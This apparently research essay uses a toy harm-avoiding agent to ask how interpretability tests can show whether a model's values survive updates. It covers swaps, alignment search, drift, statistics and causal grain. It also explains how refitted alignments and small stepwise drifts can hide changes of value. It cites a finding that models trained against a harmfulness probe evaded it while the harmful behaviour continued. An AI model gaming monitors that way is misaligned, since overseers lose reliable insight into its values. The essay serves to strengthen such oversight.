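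Ablation, which removes or blanks out a component, is cruder still. Geiger and colleagues model it with a variable that has two settings, intact and removed, and conclude that it shows whether a network uses a concept but not how. In the toy agent, cutting h off from t would lower the threshold for harmful actions to 1 both before and after update A. This would show that harm counts in both agents, but showing that it counts for more in the updated agent would require another test.

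### What counts as harm, and what harm does

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a system at some internal point into an upstream part, which turns the input into activations, and a downstream part, which turns those activations into an output. In a transformer, these might be the layers below and above a chosen layer. If we divide the toy agent at h, the upstream part determines what counts as harm and the downstream part determines how harm affects the choice.

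So far we have taken h as given. To model what determines h, we add a variable k for the kind of harm, which can be "none", "physical" or "financial", and let h be 1 for either kind of harm. Update B, which made the agent ignore financial harm, may have produced either a blind agent, whose h no longer responds to financial harm, or an indifferent agent, whose h is still 1 for financial harm but whose threshold is 1 whenever k is "financial".

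The two agents make the same choice in all fifteen cases, so no behavioural test can separate them, but swapping h can. In both swaps below, the base has a benefit of 2.

| Agent | h from a financially harmful source, copied into a harmless base | h from a physically harmful source, copied into a financially harmful base |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | refrains | refrains |
| Blind | acts | refrains |
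| Indifferent | refrains | acts |

In the first swap, the blind agent acts because its h was 0 on the source, so there was no sign of harm to copy. In the second, it receives an h of 1 and refrains, as the original agent would. The indifferent agent acts in the second swap even though its h is 1.

It's natural to judge the two agents differently. The blind agent would hold back if it registered the harm, so one might say it kept its value but lost some of its ability to see where the value applies. The indifferent agent registers the harm and acts anyway. If only the output side mattered, the blind agent would have kept harm avoidance in full.

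The output side, meaning how an appraisal affects choices, can't be enough to identify a value. Imagine an agent whose threshold rises to 3 whenever a request contains the word "urgent". The appraisal affects its choices exactly as h did in the original agent, but the agent avoids urgency rather than harm. The input side, meaning what the appraisal responds to, isn't enough either, because a malicious agent needs to recognise harm just as well as a kind one does. The malicious agent might require a benefit of 3 to act harmlessly and only 1 to hurt someone. For the same value to persist, something on both sides has to stay the same, although an appraisal's role may extend further into the network than this small model suggests.

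Requiring the whole input side to stay fixed would be too strict, because the model that learned about the dangerous combination of medicines now registers harm in requests where it previously registered none. We can allow for this by dividing the input side into two steps, one from the request to its likely consequences and one from those consequences to whether they count as harm. Learning about medicines changes the first step. The update that made the agent blind changed the second, since k still registered the financial loss but h no longer did.

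This division is easier to draw in a toy model than in practice. If a model starts to count humiliation as harm, it may have learned how much humiliation hurts people, or its values may have broadened. A network may also map words to a verdict without computing the consequences separately, which leaves an evaluator no intermediate variable to swap.

### When is an appraisal about harm?

All this assumes that h is about harm, as opposed to something that merely accompanies it. Harding sets out three conditions under which activations represent a property:

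- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding intends these as building blocks for a theory of representation. They aren't meant as a strict definition, because philosophers disagree about the details.

A network can carry information without using it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Similarly, a probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, may detect harm in a part of the network that has no effect on the output. A swap also tests whether the network uses the information.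 If copying h from a harmful case makes the agent refrain, the agent's choices depend on the information in h.

The misrepresentation condition requires that the appraisal can be wrong. In the paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues explain it with the second sameness check, B2, in the same-or-different circuit. Suppose its inputs are two smiling faces and we force B2 to 0, the setting for "different". The circuit then gives the wrong answer, provided the first check is right. The toy agent allows the same kind of error. If we hold h at 0 for a physically harmful action with a benefit of 2, the agent acts as it would if the action were harmless.

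For Harding, an appraisal is incorrect if the rest of the system downstream, using it as it usually does, processes the input as though it had a property it lacks. In one of Harding's examples, a BERT model fine-tuned to judge grammar rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher might suggest that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To assess that explanation, we need an account of what it means for BERT to get a word's part of speech wrong.

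An account of values must also allow for such errors. When a fraudster tricks the agent by disguising a harmful request, we want to say that h was wrong and that the agent still values avoiding harm. If h could never be wrong, any harm it failed to register would fall outside what h represents, and the agent would count as having a narrower value each time someone fooled it. Philosophers disagree about some of these cases. Harding notes that on certain accounts an error counts as misrepresentation only if the upstream system malfunctions, not if the environment is merely uncooperative.

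It is also unclear what makes an appraisal wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that an internal state has to be wrong by the system's own standard, not one supplied by an outside interpreter. For a language model, that standard seems to be predicting the next tokens well. If a model is continuing a story whose narrator sees nothing wrong with cruelty, appraising the cruelty as harmless may improve the prediction.

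Harding sets a standard by defining a task and a measure of better and worse outputs. But Harding concedes that language model training complicates this, because pretraining and later tuning have different objectives.

Whether the blind agent still has its old value depends on the standard used to judge h. If the standard is the task before the update, h wrongly registers financially harmful actions as harmless, so the agent has the old value and a faulty appraisal. If the standard is the training that made the agent blind, h is an accurate appraisal of physical harm, and the agent has a narrower value. The weights, activations and swap results are the same on both readings, so an evaluator has to choose the standard before comparing the two versions. The task before the update is the natural choice if the question is whether the original value survived.

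## What has to stay the same after an update, and how is it tested?

Suppose an evaluator has found a causal model that describes harm avoidance in a network, along with an alignment map that locates the model's variables in the network. After a developer updates the network, "the same causal model still fits" can mean several things, because the update can preserve one part of the original finding and change another. The parts are the graph of which variables depend on which, the mechanism for each variable, and the alignment map.

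The four readings below run from most permissive to most demanding. The percentages for the toy agent assume that harmful and harmless actions are equally common, that all five levels of benefit are equally common, and that the evaluator pairs bases with sources at random. Under these assumptions, a swap of harm that had no effect would still score 80% on the original agent, so a score in the eighties is poor.

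### Same graph

On the most permissive reading, the causal model still fits if the same variables influence one another, even if their mechanisms have changed. To test this, the evaluator swaps one variable at a time and looks for any effect. In the toy agent, swapping h should change the choice for at least one level of benefit, but it should have no effect on the choice when the evaluator holds the threshold t fixed.

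A pass means that harm still makes some difference, but it could be the wrong difference. The malicious agent, which needs less reason to hurt someone than to act harmlessly, has the same graph as the original. A fail means that a dependence has appeared or disappeared, which may be harmless. For example, if the agent learns to check whether an action is legal, t gains a new parent, but harm may still play the same role whenever the action is legal.

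### Same mechanisms, refitted alignment

A stricter reading requires the same graph and the same mechanisms but allows the variables' locations in the network to change. The evaluator keeps the old causal model, runs distributed alignment search (DAS) again on the updated network, and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs.

A pass means that some part of the updated network plays the old role. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a description doesn't single out one circuit, so two networks can both pass and still compute their answers differently at a finer level. A fail means either that a mechanism has changed or that the search missed the variable. For example, if the update moves the harm appraisal from layer 12 to layer 15 and the evaluator searches only layer 12, the agent fails the test even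 though its reasons are intact.

Each new search can also find a match that comes more from the search than from the network. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared DAS swaps with swaps of a network's entire state at the same place. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 58% to 71% of the DAS swaps' total effect went beyond what a whole-state swap achieved in its best context. A learned swap can therefore push a network further than any real change of input would, so passing the test after refitting is weaker evidence than passing without refitting.

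### Same mechanisms, frozen alignment

The evaluator can instead reuse the old rotation and choice of dimensions in the updated network. Because the evaluator adjusts nothing to make the old model fit, a pass is good evidence that the harm appraisal is still in the same place and has the same effects. But a failure may mean only that the update rotated the network's internal coordinates.

Suppose the toy agent's network stores h in one unit and g in another. An update turns these coordinates by 30 degrees, so that the units now hold

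u1 = 0.87 × h − 0.5 × g, u2 = 0.5 × h + 0.87 × g

and the later layers turn them back before making the choice. The agent makes the same choice in every case. According to the old alignment, u1 is harm, but swapping u1 now also carries over part of the source's benefit. For example, if the base is a harmless action with a benefit of 2 and the source is a harmless action with a benefit of 0, the swap should change nothing, yet the agent refrains. IIA falls to 51%, and refitting the alignment brings it back to 100%.

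The damage depends on the direction of the turn as well as its size. Suppose the network has a previously idle third unit, and the update turns the harm signal 30 degrees towards that unit instead of towards the benefit unit. The units now hold 0.87 × h, g and 0.5 × h. Swapping the first unit leaves some of the base's harm signal in the third. This changes the choice only when the base is harmful with a benefit of 1 and the source is harmless, so the frozen alignment scores 95%.

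Turns of this size occur in real models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. Tsatsos interprets the turn as partly into directions along which the requests barely vary, much like the idle unit.

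The probes read the successors' internal states without changing them, so the result doesn't show whether a frozen swap would still change what the successors do. In a second set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so part of what survived was sensitivity to alarming language.

A frozen readout can also mislead when a model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when models were trained to satisfy a fixed probe for harmfulness, their activations crossed the probe's boundary but the harmful behaviour continued.

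### Old activations in the new network

The most demanding reading requires the two versions to be interchangeable inside. The evaluator runs the old network on a source input and records the part that matches harm, then runs the updated network on a base input with the same part held at the recorded activations. For the causal model to fit, the result has to satisfy

L_new(b; Z ← Z_old(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s))

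where L_new is the updated network and Z_old(s) is the old network's activation on the source. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, moved activations between a language model and its fine-tuned versions in this way.

If the updated network passes when it receives the harm signal h from the old network, its later layers still read that signal correctly, but its earlier layers may no longer produce it. The blind agent, which no longer registers financial harm, passes this test but fails when it supplies h to the old network. The evaluator therefore needs swaps in both directions, as well as the frozen test within the updated network.

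This test can fail just because an update changes a unit's scale. Suppose the old network's harm unit is 0 or 1, and the threshold is 1 plus twice that unit. An update makes the unit 0 or 2 and the threshold 1 plus the unit. The agent chooses exactly as before, and swaps within the updated network work perfectly with the old alignment. But when the evaluator copies a 1 from the old network into the new one, the threshold rises to 2 instead of 3, so the agent wrongly acts when the benefit is 2, and the score is 90%. Copying a 2 from the new network into the old one raises the threshold to 5, beyond any available benefit, and the score is 80%.

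A translation between the two networks can remove such failures. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) learned a rotation and a scaling factor for each network so that matching parts could be exchanged in both directions, and reported the score of the worse direction. An older method, model stitching, learns a single map from one network's entire state to the other's. This test is too easy to pass because the map overwrites the whole receiving state. It therefore only has to supply one workable state for each answer, and it can draw on information that the first network never used. In small recurrent networks trained to count, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, whereas Grant's method and DAS needed about four dimensions.

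Grant also compared networks that had learned to repeat a count with others that had learned to round it or take its remainder after division by 4. DAS could match all of them to a causal model with a single number variable, but swapping the number between networks worked less well across tasks, even after the learned rotations. So two networks may each pass with a refitted alignment and still encode the variable differently.

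The result can depend on which activations the evaluator copies. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain planes into its base model raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying along a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. An evaluator who had tried only the planes might have concluded that copying activations between the models had no useful effect.

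Exchanging whole layers avoids this choice. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) describes a test that replaces a base model's late layers with those of its fine-tuned descendant and measures the effect twice, once with the base model's early layers in place and once with the descendant's. If the replacement has its full effect only with the descendant's early layers, the late layers depend on changes earlier in the network. A failed exchange of activations would then not settle whether the model's values had changed, since the early and late layers may have changed together in a way that preserved the role of harm.

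Scores in practice are rarely 0% or 100%, so "pass" in the following table means a score close to the one before the update.

| Same graph | Refitted alignment | Frozen alignment | Old activations in new network | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The tests detect no change in the role of harm |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The signal is in the same place but on a different scale |
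| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | The coordinates turned, or refitting absorbed a real change |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | The network recognises harm differently but uses the appraisal as before |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | A mechanism changed, or the variable moved out of the search's reach |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | A dependence appeared or disappeared |

### How refitting can hide update A

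The third row of the table covers two very different situations, and update A can produce one of them. That update raised the benefit at which the agent does harm from 3 to 4. An evaluator who keeps the old causal model, with all five levels of benefit, and swaps h will see a failure whenever the source is harmful and the base has a benefit of 3. The model predicts that the agent acts, and the updated agent refrains. Half of the sources are harmful and a fifth of the bases have a benefit of 3, so the swap fails in 10% of cases and IIA is 90%. (If the evaluator makes all fifteen cases equally common instead, two-thirds of the sources are harmful and IIA is 87%.)

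The evaluator might reasonably prefer a simpler description that puts benefits into three groups. Before the update, the groups {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4} give an exact model:

| Benefit | Harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Refrain | Refrain |
| Middle | Act | Refrain |
| High | Act | Act |

After update A, this model scores 90% with the old groups. But the groups are part of the alignment, because they determine which settings of the detailed model count as "low", "middle" or "high". If the evaluator refits them to {0}, {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the table is correct in every case. IIA is then 100% and every entry in the table is the same as before, even though the agent has become stricter.

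The regrouped description is true of the updated agent, for which a benefit of 3 no longer outweighs harm, but the meaning of "high" has changed. This is easy to notice in the toy agent because its benefits are numbers. A chatbot's estimate of how useful an answer would be has no such scale. If the evaluator learns the groups from the chatbot's own behaviour, a request can move from "high" to "middle" without anyone noticing.

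Even then, one could argue that the agent's concern about harm hasn't changed and that it only rates benefits lower than before. Both explanations predict the same choices. To decide between them, the evaluator would have to find the network's appraisal of benefit and check whether it changed. This requires an alignment that the evaluator did not refit to make the network match the table.

### Carrying the alignment across

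A test with a frozen alignment detects update A, but it also fails after a harmless rotation of the coordinates. Refitting the alignment avoids that false alarm but can hide update A. As a middle option, the evaluator can work out how the coordinates moved and move the old alignment with them.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, examine when this is safe. They start from constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates can preserve the match between two causal models but make the interventions strange, as in the circuit with D1 and D2. Suppose two coordinates, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. An update replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 when they match, and keeps x2 as y2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1, so x1 no longer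 has its own group of coordinates.

Their theorem identifies the changes that are guaranteed to avoid this problem for every high-level model built on the given groups. These changes re-express each group internally, without mixing it with the others, and then rearrange coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one such model, although it may leave a particular model intact. The guarantee assumes that the evaluator updates the alignment along with the coordinates.

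The toy agent's two 30-degree rotations show why the size of a group of units matters. If the old alignment had assigned both the first unit and the idle unit to harm, the rotation towards the idle unit would have stayed inside that group, and swapping the whole group would have scored 100%. The rotation towards benefit mixes harm with benefit, so no choice of whole units separates them, and the evaluator has to undo the rotation before swapping.

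In practice the evaluator has to estimate how the coordinates moved. Zaghw and colleagues separately trained networks to compress and reconstruct the same synthetic data, then ran pairs of them on identical inputs and fitted a simple map from one network's activations to the other's. They used the map to transfer edits that each changed one underlying factor in the data. The edits had a normalised error of about 0.007 in the original network and at most 0.012 in the four networks that received them. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers matched the architecture to how they generated the data and excluded six other networks that reconstructed it too poorly.

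The method is appealing for testing updates because it derives the map from ordinary runs, without using the causal model under test. In the toy agent, the map would detect the 30-degree turn, and the carried alignment would score 100%. Update A leaves the activations for h and g where they were and changes only how later steps combine them, so the map would leave the alignment unchanged and the old groups would still score 90%. The map must stay simple, however, because a very flexible one could hide real changes in what the harm appraisal responds to.

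### Many small updates

The test described so far compares one old network with one new one. A model that changes every few hours has many earlier versions, and the result depends on which one serves as the reference.

Suppose a version of the toy agent has ten levels of benefit, from 0 to 9. At first, it does harm only when the benefit is 3 or more, and each update raises that threshold by one. The evaluator swaps h and scores each version against the causal models of the previous version and the original.

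| Updates so far | Benefit needed to do harm | IIA against previous version's model | IIA against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 6 | 95% | 85% |
| 4 | 7 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 95% | 75% |
| 6 | 9 | 95% | 70% |

A developer who requires 90% agreement with the previous version approves all six updates, while one who requires 90% agreement with the original stops at the third. At Cursor's pace, six updates take little more than a day.

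This agent becomes stricter, but an agent that started at 9 and relaxed by one level per update would produce the same step-by-step scores. Those scores also don't measure how far an agent's threshold has moved from the original. If the threshold alternated between 3 and 4 with each update, every step would still score 95%, but the agent would never be more than one level from where it began. Each step at 95% can add at most 5 percentage points of disagreement with the original, so after six steps the score against the original is at least 70%. The table shows this worst case.

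Even with a fixed causal model, the test has to limit how the alignment can change. Otherwise, with the three-group description, the evaluator could enlarge the middle group after every update, from {1, 2} up to {1, ..., 8}, and the original table would score 100% each time. A completely frozen alignment is too strict, because six harmless turns of 5 degrees in the same plane add up to the 30-degree turn that reduced the original toy agent's score to 51%. For a long series of updates, it seems best to fix the causal model and its groups, keep a copy of the original network, and fit the map from the original directly to each new version. Chaining the maps from one version to the next would also let their errors build up.

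Measured against a fixed reference, deliberate improvements count as departures. If the developer deliberately makes the agent stricter, every later version will score badly against the original. The developer can then explicitly decide what the value should be and adopt a new reference, whereas a moving reference would change automatically after each update. Scoring each version against its predecessor is still useful for finding which update caused a change.

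### How many swaps are enough?

Small steps are also hard to detect because IIA comes from a sample. For a score p on n independent swaps, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

so a score of 90% on 1,000 swaps is uncertain by about 1.9 percentage points in each direction. If only 50 of those swaps involve harm, the margin for a 90% score on them is about 8.3 points. Reusing a few inputs in many combinations makes matters worse, as the swaps are then no longer independent.

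An update that lowers the true score from 90% to 89% would usually go unnoticed in two separate samples of 1,000, and ten such updates would lower it by ten points. Running both versions on the same pairs of inputs makes the drop easier to detect, because pairs on which the versions agree cancel out when the scores are compared. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) includes such paired comparisons among its statistical methods for intervention tests.

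Asiaee is mainly concerned that evaluators look at results as they arrive and stop when they seem good enough. The ordinary margin is too optimistic in that case because it assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often the evaluator looks. The simplest version is very cautious, with a margin of about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A more refined version gives a smaller margin when the results vary little. For a compressed digit-recognition network that agreed with the full network on about 99% of swaps, the refined version needed 64 runs to certify agreement of at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,141. Evaluators who try many layers and report the best must also correct for that choice. They can do this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates.

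A certificate applies only to the mix of interventions used to produce it. In Asiaee's experiments, one compressed network scored 98% when each of its units had a 10% chance of being swapped and 56% when the chance was 50%. When testing harm avoidance, an evaluator similarly has to decide how often to combine serious harm with a large benefit. The evaluator can test more of these cases and then reweight the results to estimate the original average. But Asiaee says explicitly that these methods certify the estimate and don't establish whether the causal model captures the right structure.

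Random sampling is wasteful when the evaluator already suspects how the agent may have changed. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a list of candidate causal models and looks for an intervention on which their predictions differ. It carries out that intervention, discards the models whose predictions were wrong, and repeats until no intervention within a set budget separates the remaining models. If the true model was on the list, every remaining model agrees with it on all interventions within that budget. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image on image classifiers that might have been using either the shape of a digit or the colour of its ink.

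For update A, the candidates could be five agents. Four do harm only when the benefit is at least 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively, and the fifth never does harm. The evaluator copies h from a harmful source into a base with a benefit of 3. The updated agent refrains, which rules out the first three candidates. A second swap, into a base with a benefit of 4, shows which of the remaining two is correct. Three swaps are enough to identify any of the five.

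The guarantee fails if the true model isn't on the list of candidates, and the procedure may not reveal this. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that when a classifier bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates covering that unit could be void. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the void certificates. All five candidates for the toy agent treat physical and financial harm alike. If the update had made the agent ignore financial harm, an evaluator who took h only from physically harmful sources would have certified the original threshold of 3.

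## How detailed should the description of the value be?

A causal model that separates physical from financial harm can reveal an update that affects only one of them, but each kind divides into further kinds, and it isn't obvious where to stop. The number of distinctions a causal model keeps is its grain. If the grain is very fine, nearly every update counts as a change of value. For example, if the toy agent's benefits ran from 0 to 1,000, an exact description would fail as soon as the threshold for harmful actions moved by one point. Hardly any update counts if the grain is very coarse. The description "harm sometimes changes the choice" is true of the agent after update A and after update B, and even of the malicious agent.

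Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rules for how detailed the description of a cause should be. Their examples are about pigeons, weather and heart disease rather than AI systems, so this section applies the rules to the toy agent to show what they would mean for a value.

### Neither too narrow nor too broad

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that the target's redness caused the peck and its specific shade did not, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Coloured" would be too broad a description of the cause, since she ignores green targets. A cause is proportional to its effect when it is neither too narrow nor too broad.

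Suppose the toy agent turns down a physically harmful action with a benefit of 2. Before the update, the proportional cause is that the action is harmful, because the agent would also have turned it down if the harm had been financial. The same is true after update A, which made the agent stricter. After update B, which made the agent ignore financial harm, the proportional cause is that the action is physically harmful.

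Few people defend Yablo's strict version, on which the narrower claim is false. Shapiro and Sober objected in 2012 that if a function gives 6 for both 3 and 22, it is still true that an input of 3 caused the output of 6. Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) defends the view that true causal claims can be more or less proportional. His *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes false claims, which report a dependence that doesn't exist, from claims that omit, to varying degrees, dependences that do.

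This helps with the evaluator who had meant only physical harm and so saw nothing missing after update B. "Physical harm raises the threshold to 3" was true of the original agent, but it omitted the equal effect of financial harm. Woodward's rule favours the broader description, which fails after update B. But the rule doesn't forbid the narrower description, so an evaluator who uses the narrower one has made no factual mistake.

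### Merging causes with the same effect

Causal feature learning turns a similar idea into a procedure. Chalupka and colleagues introduced it for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) and later used it to recover El Niño and La Niña from wind speeds and sea temperatures. The procedure starts from detailed states and puts two of them in the same group if intervening to produce either one has the same effect. For states x₁ and x₂ and an effect Y,

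x₁ ~ x₂ if P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every y

where do(x) means that someone sets the state to x instead of merely observing it. As Chalupka and colleagues stress in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the method ignores any structure that has nothing to do with the effect.

In the toy agent, the states are the kinds of harm and the effect is the choice. If all five levels of benefit are equally common, the agent acts with the following probabilities.

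| Kind of harm | Before | After update A | After update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Physical | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Financial | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Before either update, physical and financial harm fall into one group and harmless actions into another. Update A changes the probabilities but not the groups. Update B moves financial harm into the group of harmless actions. This matches the common intuition that A preserves harm avoidance and B damages it. But the value can be lost even if the groups stay the same, because an agent that had turned malicious would also treat physical and financial harm alike.

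Testing every state by intervention would be slow. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* proves that, in almost all cases, states that passive observation places in the same group also belong to the same causal group. An evaluator could therefore group requests by how the model ordinarily responds to them, intervene on one example from each group, and merge the groups where the intervention has the same effect. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, note that this guarantee matters only to someone who accepts the proof's measure of "almost all". A trained network isn't a random draw, so exceptions may be more common than the proof suggests.

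*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that rules of this sort choose descriptions that are either too detailed or so general that the explanation is nearly empty. Franklin-Hall compares a variable with the settings red and non-red to one with only scarlet and cyan. Sophie's pecking depends on both variables, so proportionality doesn't seem to favour the first. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (Fang and Zhang, 2024) replies that the claim about red is more informative, because it entails the claim about scarlet and cyan and is not entailed by it.

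Her other case, in which Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her, is harder to answer because the rule seems to prefer the odd variable "red or tickled". A similar problem arises for values if the toy agent's threshold also rises to 3 for illegal actions, harmful or not. The rule then merges harm and illegality into one variable, although most people would say that the agent has two values, concern for others and respect for the law. If an update removed the effect of illegality, the merged variable would no longer describe the agent, even though the agent treated harm exactly as before.

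Fang and Zhang accept the merged variable when tickling is among the possibilities under study, but they suggest that only the colours were under study in the original example. On their view, then, the right level of detail depends on a range of possibilities that someone has to choose first. To keep harm and illegality separate, an evaluator would have to restrict the test to legal actions or appeal to something other than how harm and illegality affect the choice.

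### When one variable has two effects

Merging too much causes a different problem. Spirtes and Scheines explain it in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with an invented example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. The researchers don't know this, so they measure only total cholesterol, which is medium whenever one type is high and the other is low.

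| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

We can't predict the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium, because the risk is 10% or 80% depending on how it is done. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous and warn that a randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem. The trial would measure the effect of whichever diet or drug it used, and the data wouldn't show that another way of reaching the same total had the opposite effect.

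In a second version of the example, medium total cholesterol gives a 30% risk of heart disease whichever type is high. Total cholesterol is then a good variable for predicting heart disease, but it still has no single effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. A variable may therefore be acceptable for one effect and ambiguous for another.

Fang and Zhang combine this idea with proportionality. They first require each setting of a variable to have one definite effect, then prefer the coarsest variable that meets this requirement. Harm met it in the original agent, but after update B harm is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. If an action has a benefit of 2, making it harmful stops the agent from taking it when the harm is physical but has no effect when the harm is financial.

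The overall score can hide this. Suppose again that half of all actions are harmful, and that half of those are financially harmful. Take the blind version of the agent, whose harm variable h no longer registers financial harm. When the evaluator copies h from a financially harmful source, the old causal model predicts a threshold of 3 but the agent uses 1. The two disagree if the base has a benefit of 1 or 2. This happens in

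1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10

of all swaps, so IIA is 90%. That was also the score after update A. The same number describes an agent that has become stricter about all harm and one that has stopped caring about half of it.

Sorting the swaps by the kind of harm in the source separates the two.

| Source | IIA after update A | IIA after update B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |
| Physically harmful | 80% | 100% |
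| Financially harmful | 80% | 60% |
| All sources | 90% | 90% |

If the evaluator swaps h alone, the indifferent version of the agent, which registers financial harm but gives it no weight, scores 95% and errs only when the base is financially harmful. If the evaluator swaps the kind of harm together with h, the scores are the same as in the table.

The loss is even harder to see in the average when fewer cases are financial. If only one harmful action in twenty were financial, IIA after update B would be 99%. The evaluator can find the fault only if the test cases are still labeled by kind of harm, and there was no reason to keep those labels for the original causal model. It therefore makes sense to record finer distinctions in the test set than the causal model uses.

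### Has the value ended, narrowed or become two?

Once different kinds of harm affect the updated agent differently, an accurate causal model of it must split "harm" into separate variables. Taken literally, the persistence test then implies that the original value has ended, because the model that described it no longer fits. That seems too harsh for small exceptions. If the agent stopped minding the loss of a penny and was otherwise unchanged, few people would say that it no longer valued avoiding harm.

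It is more natural to say that update B narrowed the value, because the agent treats physical harm exactly as it did before and its concern now covers fewer kinds of harm. But like small changes to the threshold, these reductions can add up over many updates until nothing of the value is left. What remains after even one update may also not be a smaller version of the same concern, since someone who never injures people but will happily ruin them doesn't seem to care only slightly less about others.

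If an update lowered the threshold for financial harm from 3 to 2 instead of to 1, "two values" would be the better answer. Both kinds of harm would still count against acting, but with different weights, so each would need its own variable. One could even say that the agent had two values all along and that they happened to have the same weight before the update.

A more detailed description avoids much of this dispute. Fang and Zhang prove that if a cause has definite effects, so does every finer version of it. A model with separate settings for physical and financial harm was therefore already correct for the original agent, although the distinction made no difference there. With that model, the evaluator can report that the threshold for physical harm stayed at 3 and the threshold for financial harm fell from 3 to 1. When comparing two versions, it is sensible to use the coarsest description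 in which every setting has a definite effect in both. Whether the result counts as a narrower value or a lost one then depends on how one defines "value", not on any further fact about the agent.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

Whether a variable has one effect, and whether a causal model fits at all, both depend on which inputs the evaluator considers. Researchers have debated this using a small puzzle. A system has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It copies x₁ into an intermediate unit and from there to the output, while x₂ doesn't affect the output. The puzzle also assumes that the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

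An evaluator proposes a causal model with an input, an intermediate step and an output, and matches the model's input to x₂. The model passes every test, giving the right output for both permitted inputs and correctly predicting how the output changes when the evaluator overrides the intermediate unit. By the formal definition it is a valid abstraction on those inputs, even though x₂ is the wrong cause. If the evaluator adds the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model's prediction is wrong for both.

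For a chatbot, x₁ might be whether a request sounds alarming, and x₂ whether it is actually harmful. If every harmful request in the test sounds alarming and no harmless one does, an evaluator could conclude that the chatbot avoids harm when it only reacts to alarming language.

One reply to the puzzle is that every causal model needs some assumption about its inputs. Behavioural tests have the same limit, since a system can always differ on an untried input, so it seems unfair to count this against causal abstraction. A related suggestion is to state explicitly that the model holds when x₁ = x₂. Such conditional descriptions are useful because many networks rely on shortcuts that work for nearly all ordinary inputs.

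Defenders of the puzzle answer that the condition makes the model's predictions correct but not its description of how the system works, because x₁ produces the output and x₂ doesn't, even when the two inputs are equal. This seems right if the aim is to find out what the system responds to. A statement that a value persists "for requests where harm and alarming language coincide" leaves open which of the two the system has ever responded to.

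Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same sort, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' answers differed from those based on shape for 26% of the edits. The researchers also prove that no amount of further data of the original kind can resolve such an ambiguity if the relevant combinations never occur in it.

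Comparisons across updates therefore need the same range of inputs before and after. If an evaluator tested the two-input system first on equal pairs and later on all four pairs, the causal model would fail on half of the inputs in the second test, even without an update. Using the same narrow range twice avoids that false alarm but misses any change outside the range.

### Several descriptions of one network

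Even with the inputs and the level of detail fixed, several causal models can fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They chose two of the several sequences of simple logical steps that compute this function, and tried every way of matching the steps to groups of neurons. Both sequences had matches with an IIA of 100%, 159 in total.

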